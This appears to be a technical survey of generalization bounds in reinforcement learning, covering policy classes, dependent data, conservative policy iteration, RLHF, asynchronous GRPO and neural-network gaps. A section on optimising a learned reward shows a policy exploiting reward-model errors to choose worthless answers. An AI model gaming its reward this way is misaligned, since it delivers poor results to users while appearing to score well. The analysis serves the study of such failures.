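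The sunflower condition alone does not guarantee efficient learning. Suppose each policy in a binary tree of states follows one path to the end and takes action 0 in every state off that path. This class satisfies the condition with a single core policy that always takes action 0, and each policy's petal is the H states on its path. But the policies can reach all 2^H state-action pairs at the last step, so finding a reward hidden at one of them still takes exponentially long. It is an open question whether efficient learning from ordinary episodes requires the sunflower condition or something weaker.

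### When the environment is easier than the worst case

The spanning capacity describes the hardest environment for a policy class, so a learner might do better in an easier one. Li studies this possibility using coverability, the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve for a given class and environment. For each state-action pair at a given step, some probability is the highest with which any policy in Π reaches that pair. Coverability is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, at the step where the sum is largest.

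In a deterministic environment, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, so the total is the number of reachable pairs. Jia and colleagues prove that random transitions can't make the worst case larger. The highest coverability over all environments therefore equals the spanning capacity.

Low coverability means that a good data distribution exists, but the learner still has to find it. Li proves that in one family of environments with constant coverability, every algorithm, even with a generative model, needs a number of samples on the order of the spanning capacity, which is exponential in the horizon. Low coverability can be enough if the learner starts with more knowledge, such as a class of value functions known to contain the right one.

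Some learners can start episodes from a distribution that already covers the relevant states. Li calls these exploratory resets and compares them with other forms of access:

| Access to the environment | What the learner can do | Results without assuming that Π contains an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary episodes | Run any policy from the start | Small spanning capacity is not enough, but adding the sunflower condition is |
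| Local simulator | Also return to any state already seen | Small spanning capacity is enough, but low coverability is not |
| Generative model | Try any action in any state | Same as for a local simulator |
| Exploratory resets | Run any policy from the start or from a distribution with good coverage | Good coverage is not enough |
| Hybrid resets | Use both a local simulator and exploratory resets | Good coverage is enough in Block MDPs |

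A Block MDP is an environment with a small number of hidden states, each of which produces its own set of observations. A camera in a building with ten rooms might produce millions of different images, but each image belongs to only one room. Li's negative results for local simulators and for exploratory resets both use Block MDPs in which the learner almost never sees the same observation twice. When the learner has both forms of access, Li's algorithm builds a small substitute environment that approximates the value of every policy in the class. The number of samples it needs depends polynomially on pushforward concentrability, a stricter measure of coverage. This measure compares the probability of reaching each state from any single state and action with that state's probability in the reset distribution.

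Expert advice can also remove the dependence on spanning capacity. Suppose the learner can ask for the expected future reward of any action if an expert takes over afterwards. If the expert's policy is in Π, Jia and colleagues state that the learner needs at most on the order of A²H² ln(|Π|/δ)/ε² episodes and the same number of questions. If the expert's policy is not in Π, there are classes for which the learner needs on the order of ℭ(Π) simulator calls or questions, even when Π contains a policy with the same value as the expert's.

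## When training changes the data it learns from

When an algorithm collects new episodes after each policy update, the data distribution moves during training. This can mean three different things:

- The new policy visits different states. An agent that has learned to jump reaches parts of a level that it never saw before. This does no harm if the algorithm scores all policies on the same stored environment draws, because the draws stay the same when the policy changes.
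- Each batch of data depends on earlier batches, so the data are not independent.
- A learned function goes out of date. Many algorithms train a critic, which predicts the return from each state, or a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Such a function learns from an old policy's data and may be wrong where the new policy goes.

### Averages without independence

Dependence alone causes little difficulty for a finite class. Let Z₁, …, Z_T be the observations in order, and let g be a function with values between 0 and 1, such as the return of one particular policy. From each g(Z_t), subtract its expected value given all earlier observations. The difference has mean zero whatever happened before, and a running total of such differences is a martingale. Hoeffding's proof still works for martingales if we take the expectations one observation at a time, starting with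 the last. The result is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality:

P( |(1/T) Σ (g(Z_t) − E[g(Z_t) | Z₁, …, Z_{t−1}])| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Tε²).

The right-hand side is the same as for independent data and the union bound still applies, so a class of a million functions still requires 3,501 observations at ε = δ = 0.05. A cover that measures the distance between two functions by their largest difference over all possible draws also works, because its representatives do not depend on the data.

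The proof that counts behaviours on the sample fails when later data depend on earlier data. It randomly swaps observations with those of a ghost sample, which is valid for independent data because swapping one observation does not affect the others. With dependent data, swapping Z₃ changes the distribution of every observation from Z₄ onwards.

### How thresholds can fit random answers

Threshold policies show that the bound itself can fail, not just its proof. In each round, an experimenter shows the agent an obstacle at some distance between 0 and 1, and a fair coin flip determines whether jumping or waiting is correct. A policy with threshold θ jumps if the obstacle is closer than θ. Regardless of earlier rounds, every policy has a 50% chance of being right in the next round.

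The experimenter chooses the distances by binary search, starting with 0.5. If the coin makes jumping correct, all thresholds above 0.5 are right and the next distance is 0.75. If it makes waiting correct, the next distance is 0.25. Each new distance is the midpoint of the interval of thresholds that have been right in every round so far. This interval halves each round but is never empty, so after T rounds some threshold has been right all T times.

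That policy has a sample average of 1, while its conditional expectations are all 1/2. The gap stays at 1/2 however long the experiment runs, even though the class has VC dimension 1 and about 3,500 independent levels were enough for an error of 0.05. The class can produce only T + 1 patterns of actions on any T distances fixed in advance, but here the distances depend on the coin, which lets the class match all 2^T sequences of correct answers.

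An opponent can also use binary search against a learner that predicts which action is correct without randomizing. The opponent always declares the other action correct, so the learner is wrong in every round, even though some threshold would have been right in all of them.

The search ends because the thresholds have finite precision. With 32-bit thresholds, it lasts at most 32 rounds, and the finite-class bound requires 5,174 observations. Ordinary training doesn't choose levels this adversarially, but a curriculum that keeps picking levels at the edge of the current policy's ability comes closer to doing so.

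### Sequential covers and sequential Rademacher complexity

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, replace the list of inputs with a binary tree. The root contains the first input. A random sign then determines which branch to follow, and the next node contains the next input. Write z_t(σ) for the input that the signs σ₁, …, σ_{t−1} lead to. The sequential Rademacher complexity of a class G on this tree is

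E_σ [ max over g in G of (σ₁g(z₁(σ)) + … + σ_T g(z_T(σ))) / T ].

The complexity of the class is the largest value over all trees. For threshold policies, the binary-search tree gives 1/2 at every T, because for any sequence of signs, some threshold policy jumps exactly at the plus signs. The ordinary Rademacher complexity of these policies is at most 0.8/√T.

Rakhlin and colleagues explain that the expected largest gap between the average conditional expectation and the sample average is at most twice the sequential complexity, however the data depend on the past. A matching lower bound holds for the worst kind of dependence. So a class has a uniform law of large numbers for all dependent data if and only if its sequential complexity tends to zero as the sample grows.

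Covers also need a new definition. A sequential cover is a set of trees with numbers at their nodes. For every function in the class and every path, some tree in the cover must be close to the function's values along that path. Different trees may cover the same function on different paths, which can make the cover much smaller.

For example, take a tree of depth 20 with a different input at each of its 1,048,575 nodes, and a class that has, for each input, a function equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere. These functions all differ on the tree, but each equals 1 at most once along any path. So 21 trees are enough for a cover: one with zeros everywhere, and one for each level with ones at that level and zeros elsewhere. The H + 1 simple policies that reproduce all trajectories of the singleton class work the same way. A cover for thresholds on the binary-search tree needs at least 2²⁰ trees, because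 each tree can match only one of the 2²⁰ sequences of correct answers.

The Littlestone dimension, the sequential counterpart of the VC dimension, is the depth of the deepest tree on which the class can match the signs along every path. If all nodes at the same depth must contain the same input, this definition gives the VC dimension, so the VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension. A class of Littlestone dimension d has an exact sequential cover of at most C(T, 0) + … + C(T, d) trees, the same sum as in Sauer's lemma. The Littlestone dimension is 1 for singletons and infinite for thresholds.

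A bound that holds for all dependent data may be too loose for a particular process. *Online Learning* (2011) defines a sequential complexity that also depends on the process that generates the data. For independent data, it equals the ordinary Rademacher complexity, and it never exceeds the worst-case complexity over trees.

### Threshold, star and eluder dimensions

Li compares three other ways to measure how a policy class can surprise a learner. Choose a reference policy π₀ from a class with two actions, then list states x₁, …, x_m and policies π₁, …, π_m. Each dimension is the length of the longest list that satisfies a condition for every i:

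- For the threshold dimension, π_i agrees with π₀ on all states before x_i and differs from it at x_i and every later state.
- For the star number, π_i differs from π₀ at x_i and agrees with it on all the other states.
- For the policy eluder dimension, π_i agrees with π₀ on all states before x_i and differs from it at x_i. The later states don't matter.

A large eluder dimension means a learner can check a policy on many states and still be wrong about the next one. In the table, a parity policy on 20 bits chooses its action based on whether a particular subset of the bits contains an even or odd number of ones.

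| Class | VC | Littlestone | Threshold | Star | Eluder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on an interval | 1 | infinite | infinite | 2 | infinite |
| Singletons on infinitely many states | 1 | 1 | 2 | infinite | infinite |
| Parities on 20 bits | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The threshold dimension is finite exactly when the Littlestone dimension is, so it determines whether a uniform law holds for all dependent data. The star number matters for exploration; with singletons, for example, a learner can test a thousand states and still miss the one where the right policy acts differently.

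Every list that satisfies the threshold or star condition also satisfies the eluder condition, so the eluder dimension is at least as large as the other two. Li proves that the eluder dimension is at most 4 to the power of the larger of those two. The proof starts with an eluder list of length m and colours each pair of positions according to whether the earlier policy agrees with π₀ at the later state. By Ramsey's theorem, there is a set of at least log₄ m positions whose pairs all have the same colour. If the earlier policy agrees with π₀ in all those pairs, the positions form a star list, and otherwise they form a threshold list.

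Li also cites a result by Hanneke that the eluder dimension is at least log₂|Π|. Every infinite class with two actions therefore has infinite eluder dimension, and by Li's inequality, at least one of its threshold dimension and star number is infinite. If such a class uses the same policy at every step, its spanning capacity is at least H + 1, and it is 2^H if the threshold dimension is infinite.

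Sample bounds based on the eluder dimension are thus useful only after someone reduces an infinite class to finitely many policies or restricts the states. In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with Policy Space Generalization*, Mou, Wen and Chen (2020) prove a bound of order H · (eluder dimension) · (1/Δ² + 1/ε) samples, up to logarithmic factors, for learners with a simulator. They assume that Π contains the unique optimal policy and that its action is better than every other candidate action by at least Δ in every state. They also prove a lower bound proportional to the Littlestone dimension.

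One of their examples uses linear policies with weight vectors of length 1 that are at least 0.1 apart. For a million such policies and independent Gaussian features, the longest eluder sequence has at most about 2,100 states with 95% probability. The general bound for a million policies is 999,999.

### Independent patients, changing treatments

Binary search needs someone to choose the inputs, but in many applications the environment draws remain independent and only the behaviour policy adapts. For example, patients may arrive at a hospital independently while the hospital changes its treatment probabilities in response to earlier results. *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with one decision per patient.

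Importance weights still give unbiased estimates here. The hospital sets its probabilities before it observes each patient's outcome, so each weighted outcome has expected value V(π) given everything that happened before. Each policy's gap is therefore a martingale average.

The difficulty is that adaptive methods usually try unpromising treatments less and less often. Let g_t be a lower limit on the probability of every treatment for patient t. Zhan and colleagues prove that in the worst case, every method's expected loss relative to the best policy in the class is at least of order

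√( d / (g₁ + … + g_T) ),

where d is the Natarajan dimension. The sum in the denominator is the expected number of times the hospital tries a treatment that always has the minimum probability. The table shows how many patients it takes to match the sum for 10,000 patients in a trial with two equally likely treatments.

| Minimum probability for patient t | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10,000 |
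| 1/(2√t) | 25 million |
| 1/(2t) | more than 10⁴³⁰⁰ |
| 1/(2t²) | no number is enough |

In the last row, the sum never exceeds 0.83, so the hospital may never try the better treatment at all.

Zhan and colleagues also give a method that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It predicts each outcome from earlier patients and uses importance weights only to correct the prediction error. It then averages the results, weighting patient t in proportion to g_t because observations with little exploration are noisier. The proof uses random signs on a tree, as in the sequential theory, but the final bound depends on a cover of the policy class rather than on the Littlestone dimension. For two actions, the VC dimension is enough. Threshold policies are therefore easy to learn in this setting, where nobody can place the next patient in the middle of the remaining interval.

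In *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data*, Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021) obtain the same rate using only importance weights when the minimum probability falls as t^(−β). The loss is of order T^(−(1−β)/2), compared with T^(−(1/2−β)) in the first version of Zhan and colleagues' analysis. For β = 1/4, halving the loss takes about 6 times as many patients, rather than 16 times as many.

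The improvement comes from using the variance of the weights, which grows as 1/g rather than 1/g². Bibaut and colleagues also measure the complexity of the class before applying the weights, so large weights do not make the cover larger. They assume bounded losses and a limit on the number of pairs of functions needed to bound every function in the class from above and below.

Both papers treat one decision at a time. For an episode with H decisions, the probability of a particular action sequence can be as small as g_t^H, and the number of episodes needed can again grow exponentially with H.

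### Old advantages in new states

A critic can be accurate for the old policy and still mislead an update. The performance difference lemma, which *On- and Off-Policy Monotonic Policy Improvement* (2017) credits to Kakade and Langford (2002), shows where the error arises. Let A_h(s, a) be the advantage of action a in state s at step h. This is the change in expected return if the old policy π takes a there instead of choosing for itself, then continues as usual. For any new policy π′,

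V(π′) − V(π) = E_{π′}[ A₁(s₁, a₁) + … + A_H(s_H, a_H) ].

To prove this, let W_h be the expected return from following π′ for h steps and π for the rest. Then W₀ = V(π) and W_H = V(π′). The difference W_h − W_{h−1} comes only from the action at step h, in a state that π′ has reached, so it equals the expected advantage at that step. Adding up the differences gives the lemma.

The advantages belong to the old policy, but the expectation is over states that the new policy visits. A learner with data from π can only average over the old states. Suppose rewards are never negative, the return is at most 1, and the policies' action probabilities differ by at most α in total variation at every state. The error from using the old states then has two factors:

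- In any state, the average advantage of π′ is at most α in absolute value, because the average advantage of π over its own actions is zero.
- By the coupling bound, the two policies have separated before step h with probability at most (h − 1)α.

The error at step h is at most 2α · (h − 1)α, and the total is at most H(H − 1)α². The improvement can be as large as Hα. For H = 100 and α = 0.001, the error is at most 0.0099 and the improvement can be up to 0.1. For α = 0.01, the error bound is 0.99 and the improvement can be up to 1, so the bound is almost uninformative.

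Conservative policy iteration, also by Kakade and Langford, uses this fact. Each update has three steps:

1. Run the current policy π and estimate the advantages of different actions in the states it visits.
2. Find the policy π̂ in Π with the highest expected total advantage in those states. Call this total G.
3. Form a new policy that follows π̂ with probability β at each step and π otherwise.

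The value rises by at least βG − β²H(H − 1). This lower bound is largest at β = G/(2H(H − 1)), where it equals G²/(4H(H − 1)). For H = 100 and G = 0.2, β is about 0.00001 and the guaranteed gain per update is about one millionth. Practical methods take much larger steps, so they don't have this guarantee.

If each update uses fresh episodes, the states come from a policy fixed before the batch, so the search for π̂ is a one-step problem. The VC or Natarajan dimension of Π then controls the estimation error for all candidate policies, even if their returns are very complicated.

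The condition on α can also be weaker. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) bounds the shift in visited states by an average difference between the policies instead of the largest difference at any state. For discounted problems, *Dual Policy Iteration* (2018) shows that if the average total variation distance between the policies is at most β, the absolute changes in state probabilities sum to at most 2β/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.001, this bound is 0.2.

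### Optimising a learned reward

A reward model can have a small error on its training data and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose all but one in 10,000 of a language model's answers have a true reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores these correctly. The remaining answers have a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives them a score of 1. The mean squared error on answers from the original model is only 0.0001. A policy that maximises the learned reward always gives one of the bad answers, so its learned reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

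Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound this kind of error. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model on human preferences and then optimises a language model against it. Write L for the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. The difference between a policy's expected learned reward and its expected true reward is at most

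C(π) · √L,

where C(π) is the root mean square importance weight from the reward model's training distribution to the new policy's. In the example, √L is 0.01 and C(π) is 100, so the bound is 1 and equals the actual difference. The bound requires the training distribution to give positive probability to everything that the policy produces. It also uses the error relative to the true reward, which preference labels usually do not reveal.

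Most RLHF methods subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the original one. The penalty is a constant λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. The best policy for this objective multiplies each old probability by exp(learned reward/λ) and rescales. In the example, a small change in λ makes a large difference:

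| Penalty strength λ | Probability of the worthless answer | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.5% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.04 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

In the bound by Tang and colleagues, adding training prompts reduces only the sampling error. It does not reduce the reward error or the error from clipping the penalty, a common way to limit the effect of extreme probability ratios.

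Here, each prompt is one draw of the environment, and several answers to the same prompt do not replace new prompts. For a fixed policy without a penalty, the sampling bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.063 for 1,000 prompts with eight answers each, and 0.033 for 8,000 prompts with one answer each. If processing a new prompt takes more compute than generating another answer, the best number of answers per prompt grows as the ratio of the two compute requirements to the power 2/3, so a ratio of 8 gives four answers.

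One remedy is to update the reward model along with the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model with importance weights that favour answers typical of the current policy. Retraining once every few updates was enough to improve on baseline methods in summarization and chatbot tasks. The method needs the old policy's probability for every training answer. The weights also cannot supply information about answers missing from the data.

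Collecting new labels in the right places avoids that limit. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the loss in terms of the remaining reward error and a coverage factor. The labelled answers must cover the models between the best one for the learned reward and the best one for the true reward. The true reward is unknown in advance, so the method has to cover a class of possible rewards.

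With stronger assumptions, the loss can shrink to zero as the data grow. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves a rate of 1/√n if the reward is linear in known features and the data cover those features.

### Guarantees for the policies that training visits

A uniform bound covers every policy in Π, but a training run visits only a few of them. If we evaluate each update's policy on fresh environment draws, Hoeffding's inequality applies to that policy. A union bound over all K updates then requires ln(2K/δ)/(2ε²) draws per update. With K = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, this is 2,120 draws per update and 2.12 million in total.

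The total number of fresh draws is the same for a policy with 100 parameters as for one with a billion. For linear softmax policies with 100 weights and H = 100, it is more than six times the 324,000 reusable draws that the better cover requires. When the class is large enough, fresh draws require fewer draws in total than reusable ones.

The average value along the path is much easier to estimate. With one fresh episode per update, the average logged return over 738 updates is within 0.05 of the average value of the policies used, with 95% probability. This follows from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality and needs no bound on the complexity of Π. The guarantee no longer applies once training returns to old levels or prompts, because the current policy then depends on them.

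Accurate scores do not ensure that training reaches a good policy. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that several algorithms reach one under a condition called variational gradient dominance. Under this condition, a policy far below the best in the class can improve noticeably by moving a little towards some other policy in the class. More precisely, the gap between a policy's performance and the best in the class must be at most ν times the largest improvement predicted by the gradient, plus a constant ε_vgd. The condition does not require Π to contain an optimal policy, and it is weaker than the usual assumptions of completeness and coverage.

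A combination lock shows how the condition can fail. Suppose the lock has 20 steps with two actions each, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward of 1. A policy that acts at random has a value of about one in a million. The gradient predicts an improvement of only about 0.00002 from moving towards the right policy, so ν must be at least about 52,000.

Sherman and colleagues interpret conservative policy iteration as the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly finds the best point for a linear approximation and moves part of the way towards it. After K updates, the shortfall is of order

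ν²/K + ν · ε_fit + ε_vgd,

where ε_fit is the error in estimating the objective at each update. The table compares this with their bounds for three other algorithms. It shows the updates and accuracy needed to bring each term except ε_vgd down to 0.01 for ν = 10, before constants and factors of the horizon.

| Algorithm | Updates | Permitted fitting error | Policies in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | 10,000 | 10⁻³ | grows with the number of updates |
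| Steepest descent policy optimization | 1 million | 10⁻⁸ | at most 2 |
| Doubly approximate conservative policy iteration | 1 million | 10⁻¹² | at most 2 |
| Policy mirror descent, earlier analysis | 1 million | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | at most 2 |

Conservative policy iteration has the best bound but must store every policy in its mixture, which is impractical for large neural networks. The other three bounds assume that Π is convex, meaning that mixing the action probabilities of two policies gives another policy in the class. Neural-network classes are usually not convex. The sample sizes depend on the logarithm of the covering number, not on the number of states. Sherman and colleagues measured the condition in several standard environments and found reasonable values of its parameters.

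### When training loses the best answers

An optimiser can get stuck even without sampling error. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that already give the best answer fairly often before reinforcement learning starts. It measures a model's coverage by the expected number of answers the model must sample to get a best one, averaged over prompts.

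One example has a single prompt and a separate parameter for each answer. The initial model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best answer. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, then follows the exact gradient. The expected reward rises steadily, but the probability of the best answer first falls until the expected number of attempts is exponential in 1/√ε, where ε is the target gap from the best reward. The number of updates needed to reach that target is at least proportional to this number of attempts.

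Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 1/6, another has reward 0.9 and probability 1/2, and the remaining probability is spread over many answers with reward 0. The gradient for each answer's parameter is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.617. This is 0.064 for the best answer and 0.142 for the more common one. Once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the common answer's gain is large enough to lower the best answer's probability from the first update.

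A KL penalty towards the original model does not prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too weak to preserve the best answer. Huang and colleagues instead use a strong penalty and regularly reset the reference to the current policy. Each stage between resets makes a small, safe improvement, and many stages together can move the policy far from the original model. For linear softmax policies with fixed features, they prove that versions of several common algorithms reach a near-optimal policy. The total numbers of samples and gradient steps depend on the original model's coverage.

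This result follows the policies that training visits and does not bound the generalization gap for all of Π.

### Answers from an older model

Large training systems often generate answers and update the model at the same time, so the model may have changed several times before an answer reaches the optimiser. *GAC* (2026) writes the resulting gradient estimate as the sum of the true gradient, a bias from the outdated answers, and random noise. Averaging over more answers reduces the noise but not the bias.

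Importance weights can remove the bias, but they become large for long answers. If each token is 1% more likely under the current model, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a weight of about 21,000. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models, clips such weights to limit their size. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives a convergence bound for algorithms of this type. The bound shows that stale answers can make the weighted gradient estimates very variable, and that clipping reduces this variability but adds bias.

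Experiments suggest that moderate delays often do little harm. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, divided training into a few large stages, such as four, and generated all the answers for a stage before optimising on them. With looser clipping and a rule that discards some harmful updates, the method matched or exceeded standard GRPO on mathematics problems for five language models and took about half the time. *Stale but Stable* (2026) found that updates with a fixed clipping range became less stable as the delay grew, and it adjusts the range to the age of the data. Other systems limit the delay or wait for new answers before each update, according to the overview in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026).

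The delay can also depend on the prompt. In the logs of *DORA* (2026), a system that allows answers to be up to three updates old, stale answers were correct less often than fresh ones, but the difference disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Hard problems get longer answers, which take more time to generate and are more likely to arrive after an update. The median length was 1,495 tokens for answers that were one update old and 1,015 for fresh ones. A system that trains on whichever answers finish first would therefore have too many easy prompts in its early batches, even if it drew the prompts independently.

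## What the bounds say about neural-network policies

A bound on the generalization gap is vacuous if it is at least as large as the largest possible gap. When returns lie between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 1, so any bound of 1 or more is vacuous.

For large neural networks, the finite-class bound is vacuous. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from 2024, has about 7.6 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 122 billion bits, so ln|Π| is about 84 billion. Suppose we train all the parameters on 7,500 maths problems, with a return of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is about 2,400, although the gap can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only with more than 42 billion problems, and reducing it to 0.05 requires about 17 trillion. Bounds based on covering numbers or VC-type dimensions aren't much better, because for general networks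 they also grow with the number of parameters.

### Gaps measured in games

The measured gaps are far smaller. Cobbe and colleagues trained Nature-CNN, an older design with three convolutional layers, and the deeper IMPALA-CNN on CoinRun. The table shows the percentage of levels on which each agent got the coin, averaged over five runs. The last column gives Hoeffding's bound, in percentage points at δ = 0.05, for a single policy fixed before the levels were drawn.

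| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training / new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training / new levels | Bound for one fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 | 13.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 | 6.1 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 / 75.6 | 97.8 / 90.9 | 3.0 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 2.1 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 1.1 |

With 4,000 or more training levels, the IMPALA network's generalization gap is no larger than the sampling error Hoeffding's inequality allows for a policy not trained on those levels. Both networks have hundreds of thousands of parameters. With 16,000 levels, even a network of 100,000 parameters stored at 16 bits each would have a finite-class bound of 5.9, or 590 percentage points.

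For the bound to equal the 17-point gap measured for Nature-CNN at 2,000 levels, the policy class would have to be small enough to index with about 162 bits, or roughly ten 16-bit parameters. The other gaps in the table correspond to even smaller classes.

The number of levels needed to close the gap depends on the task. In a maze game, Cobbe and colleagues measured scores of 99.2% on training mazes and 87.5% on new ones after training on 16,000 mazes. The two scores became equal, at 99.1%, only with 128,000 training mazes. When training used 500 CoinRun levels, standard remedies such as penalising large weights or masking random parts of the image improved scores on new levels, and adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more. None of these methods changes a finite-class bound for the network, because they affect which policy training finds but not how many policies are available.

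Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and some games took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. They also made the IMPALA network four times wider, which multiplies its parameters by about 16 and the finite-class bound by about four, but the wider networks did better on new levels after training on 500 levels.

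### Training on a single problem

The mismatch is more extreme in recent experiments with language models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, on one maths problem over and over. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a pool of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same accuracy.

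For one draw, even Hoeffding's bound for a single fixed policy is 1.36, so no bound in this report could have predicted the result from the size of the training set. A uniform bound also doesn't explain how accuracy changed during training. Accuracy on the training problem levelled off near 100% within 100 steps, but average accuracy on six test sets rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with one of the problems. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank even though the sample score, the sample size and the policy class stayed the same.

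Much of the gain probably reflects abilities that the model already had. One of the most effective problems is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail, and the untrained model usually gets every step right except the final cube root. For some problems, Wang and colleagues trace much of the improvement to the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. Rewarding the model only for varied output, not for correct answers, raised its MATH500 score by 27.4 points.

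The experimenters also selected the single problem rather than drawing it at random. They first trained on the whole pool for 500 steps and ranked its problems by how much the model's accuracy on each had varied. Many other problems also produced gains of about 30 points or more, so the choice mattered less than one might expect from this procedure. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) constructs a synthetic problem that combines several subjects. Training on it improved reasoning across subjects more than training on any single natural problem did.

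The pool does allow a useful bound, though, if we count training problems instead of parameters. If we fix the random seeds and the training recipe in advance, training on any one of the 1,209 problems produces a single policy, and the other 1,208 problems play no part in its training. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to the policy's score on those 1,208, and a union bound over the 1,209 policies covers any way of choosing among them. At δ = 0.05, the chosen policy's accuracy on the other 1,208 problems is within 6.7 points of its accuracy on new problems from the same source, or within 8.7 points if the experimenter can also choose among 2,000 checkpoints per run. This is a simple sample compression bound, which applies when a small part of the sample determines the trained policy. It requires that the base model was not already trained on the pool.

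### Can a uniform bound explain deep learning at all?

One response to vacuous bounds is to shrink the policy class. Training never reaches most of the policies a network could represent, so a bound might cover only those it does reach. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue that even a bound restricted in this way can be vacuous. Their examples are one-step classification problems.

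They allow the bound every advantage. It may ignore all classifiers that the algorithm never produces, and it may exclude a fraction δ of possible training samples. The argument then has four steps:

1. Every training sample S has a "bad" twin S′, constructed so that S′ has the same distribution as S.
2. The classifier trained on S has a small error ε on new data but misclassifies every point in S′.
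3. The bound has to exclude the same samples for all classifiers. If δ is at most 1/4, S and S′ both escape exclusion with probability at least 1/2, so some pair remains for which the second step holds.
4. On the sample S′, the classifier trained on S has a sample error of 1 and a true error of at most ε. The uniform bound must cover this gap, so it is at least 1 − ε.

A linear example shows how the first two steps can both hold. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal the label, and D noise coordinates, where D is much larger than the number of training points, m. One pass of gradient descent from zero gives the signal a useful weight and sets the noise weights to the sum of the training points' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. In the paper's units, the signal then contributes 4 to the score for the correct label. On a training point, the noise weights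 add about 32 more. On a new point, they add a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D), because the new point's noise is nearly perpendicular to the training noise vectors. For D = 1,000m, this standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier is almost always right on new points.

The twin of a training point has the same signal and label but the opposite noise. Its score is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier misclassifies it. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, the twin sample is as likely as the original.

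Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained network with 100,000 hidden units. The two classes were points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. To build each twin sample, they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) explains that this leaves the data distribution unchanged because the points are uniform on both spheres. The network's test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, but the network misclassified every point in the twin samples.

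Some published bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. In tests on a standard set of handwritten digits, with updates after every example, these bounds grew as m^0.68 while the test error fell as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples. Larger batches gave better results.

This argument has three limits. First, it concerns two-sided bounds. The classifier looks much worse on the twin sample than it is, but a guarantee for a trained policy only has to rule out that the policy looks better than it is. The example doesn't contradict such a one-sided bound, although Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing proof techniques are hard to make purely one-sided. Second, the argument leaves open whether uniform bounds work when training explicitly penalises large weights, a caveat repeated in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). Third, it doesn't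 contradict the theorem that classification is learnable exactly when the VC dimension is finite. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the theorem is about learning under every distribution, while the puzzle of deep learning is about one algorithm on one distribution.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the failure for the trained classifier and apply the uniform bound to a simpler surrogate of it. They split the expected gap of the trained classifier into three parts:

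- how much larger its true error is than the surrogate's;
- the surrogate's own gap between true error and sample error;
- how much larger the surrogate's sample error is than the trained classifier's.

A uniform bound over the possible surrogates controls the second part, and the other two need separate arguments. In the linear example, a natural surrogate sets all the noise weights to zero and keeps only the few signal weights, so the class of possible surrogates is small. A direct calculation shows that the noise rarely changes the predicted label on a new point, which controls the first part. The third part is close to zero because both classifiers fit the training data.

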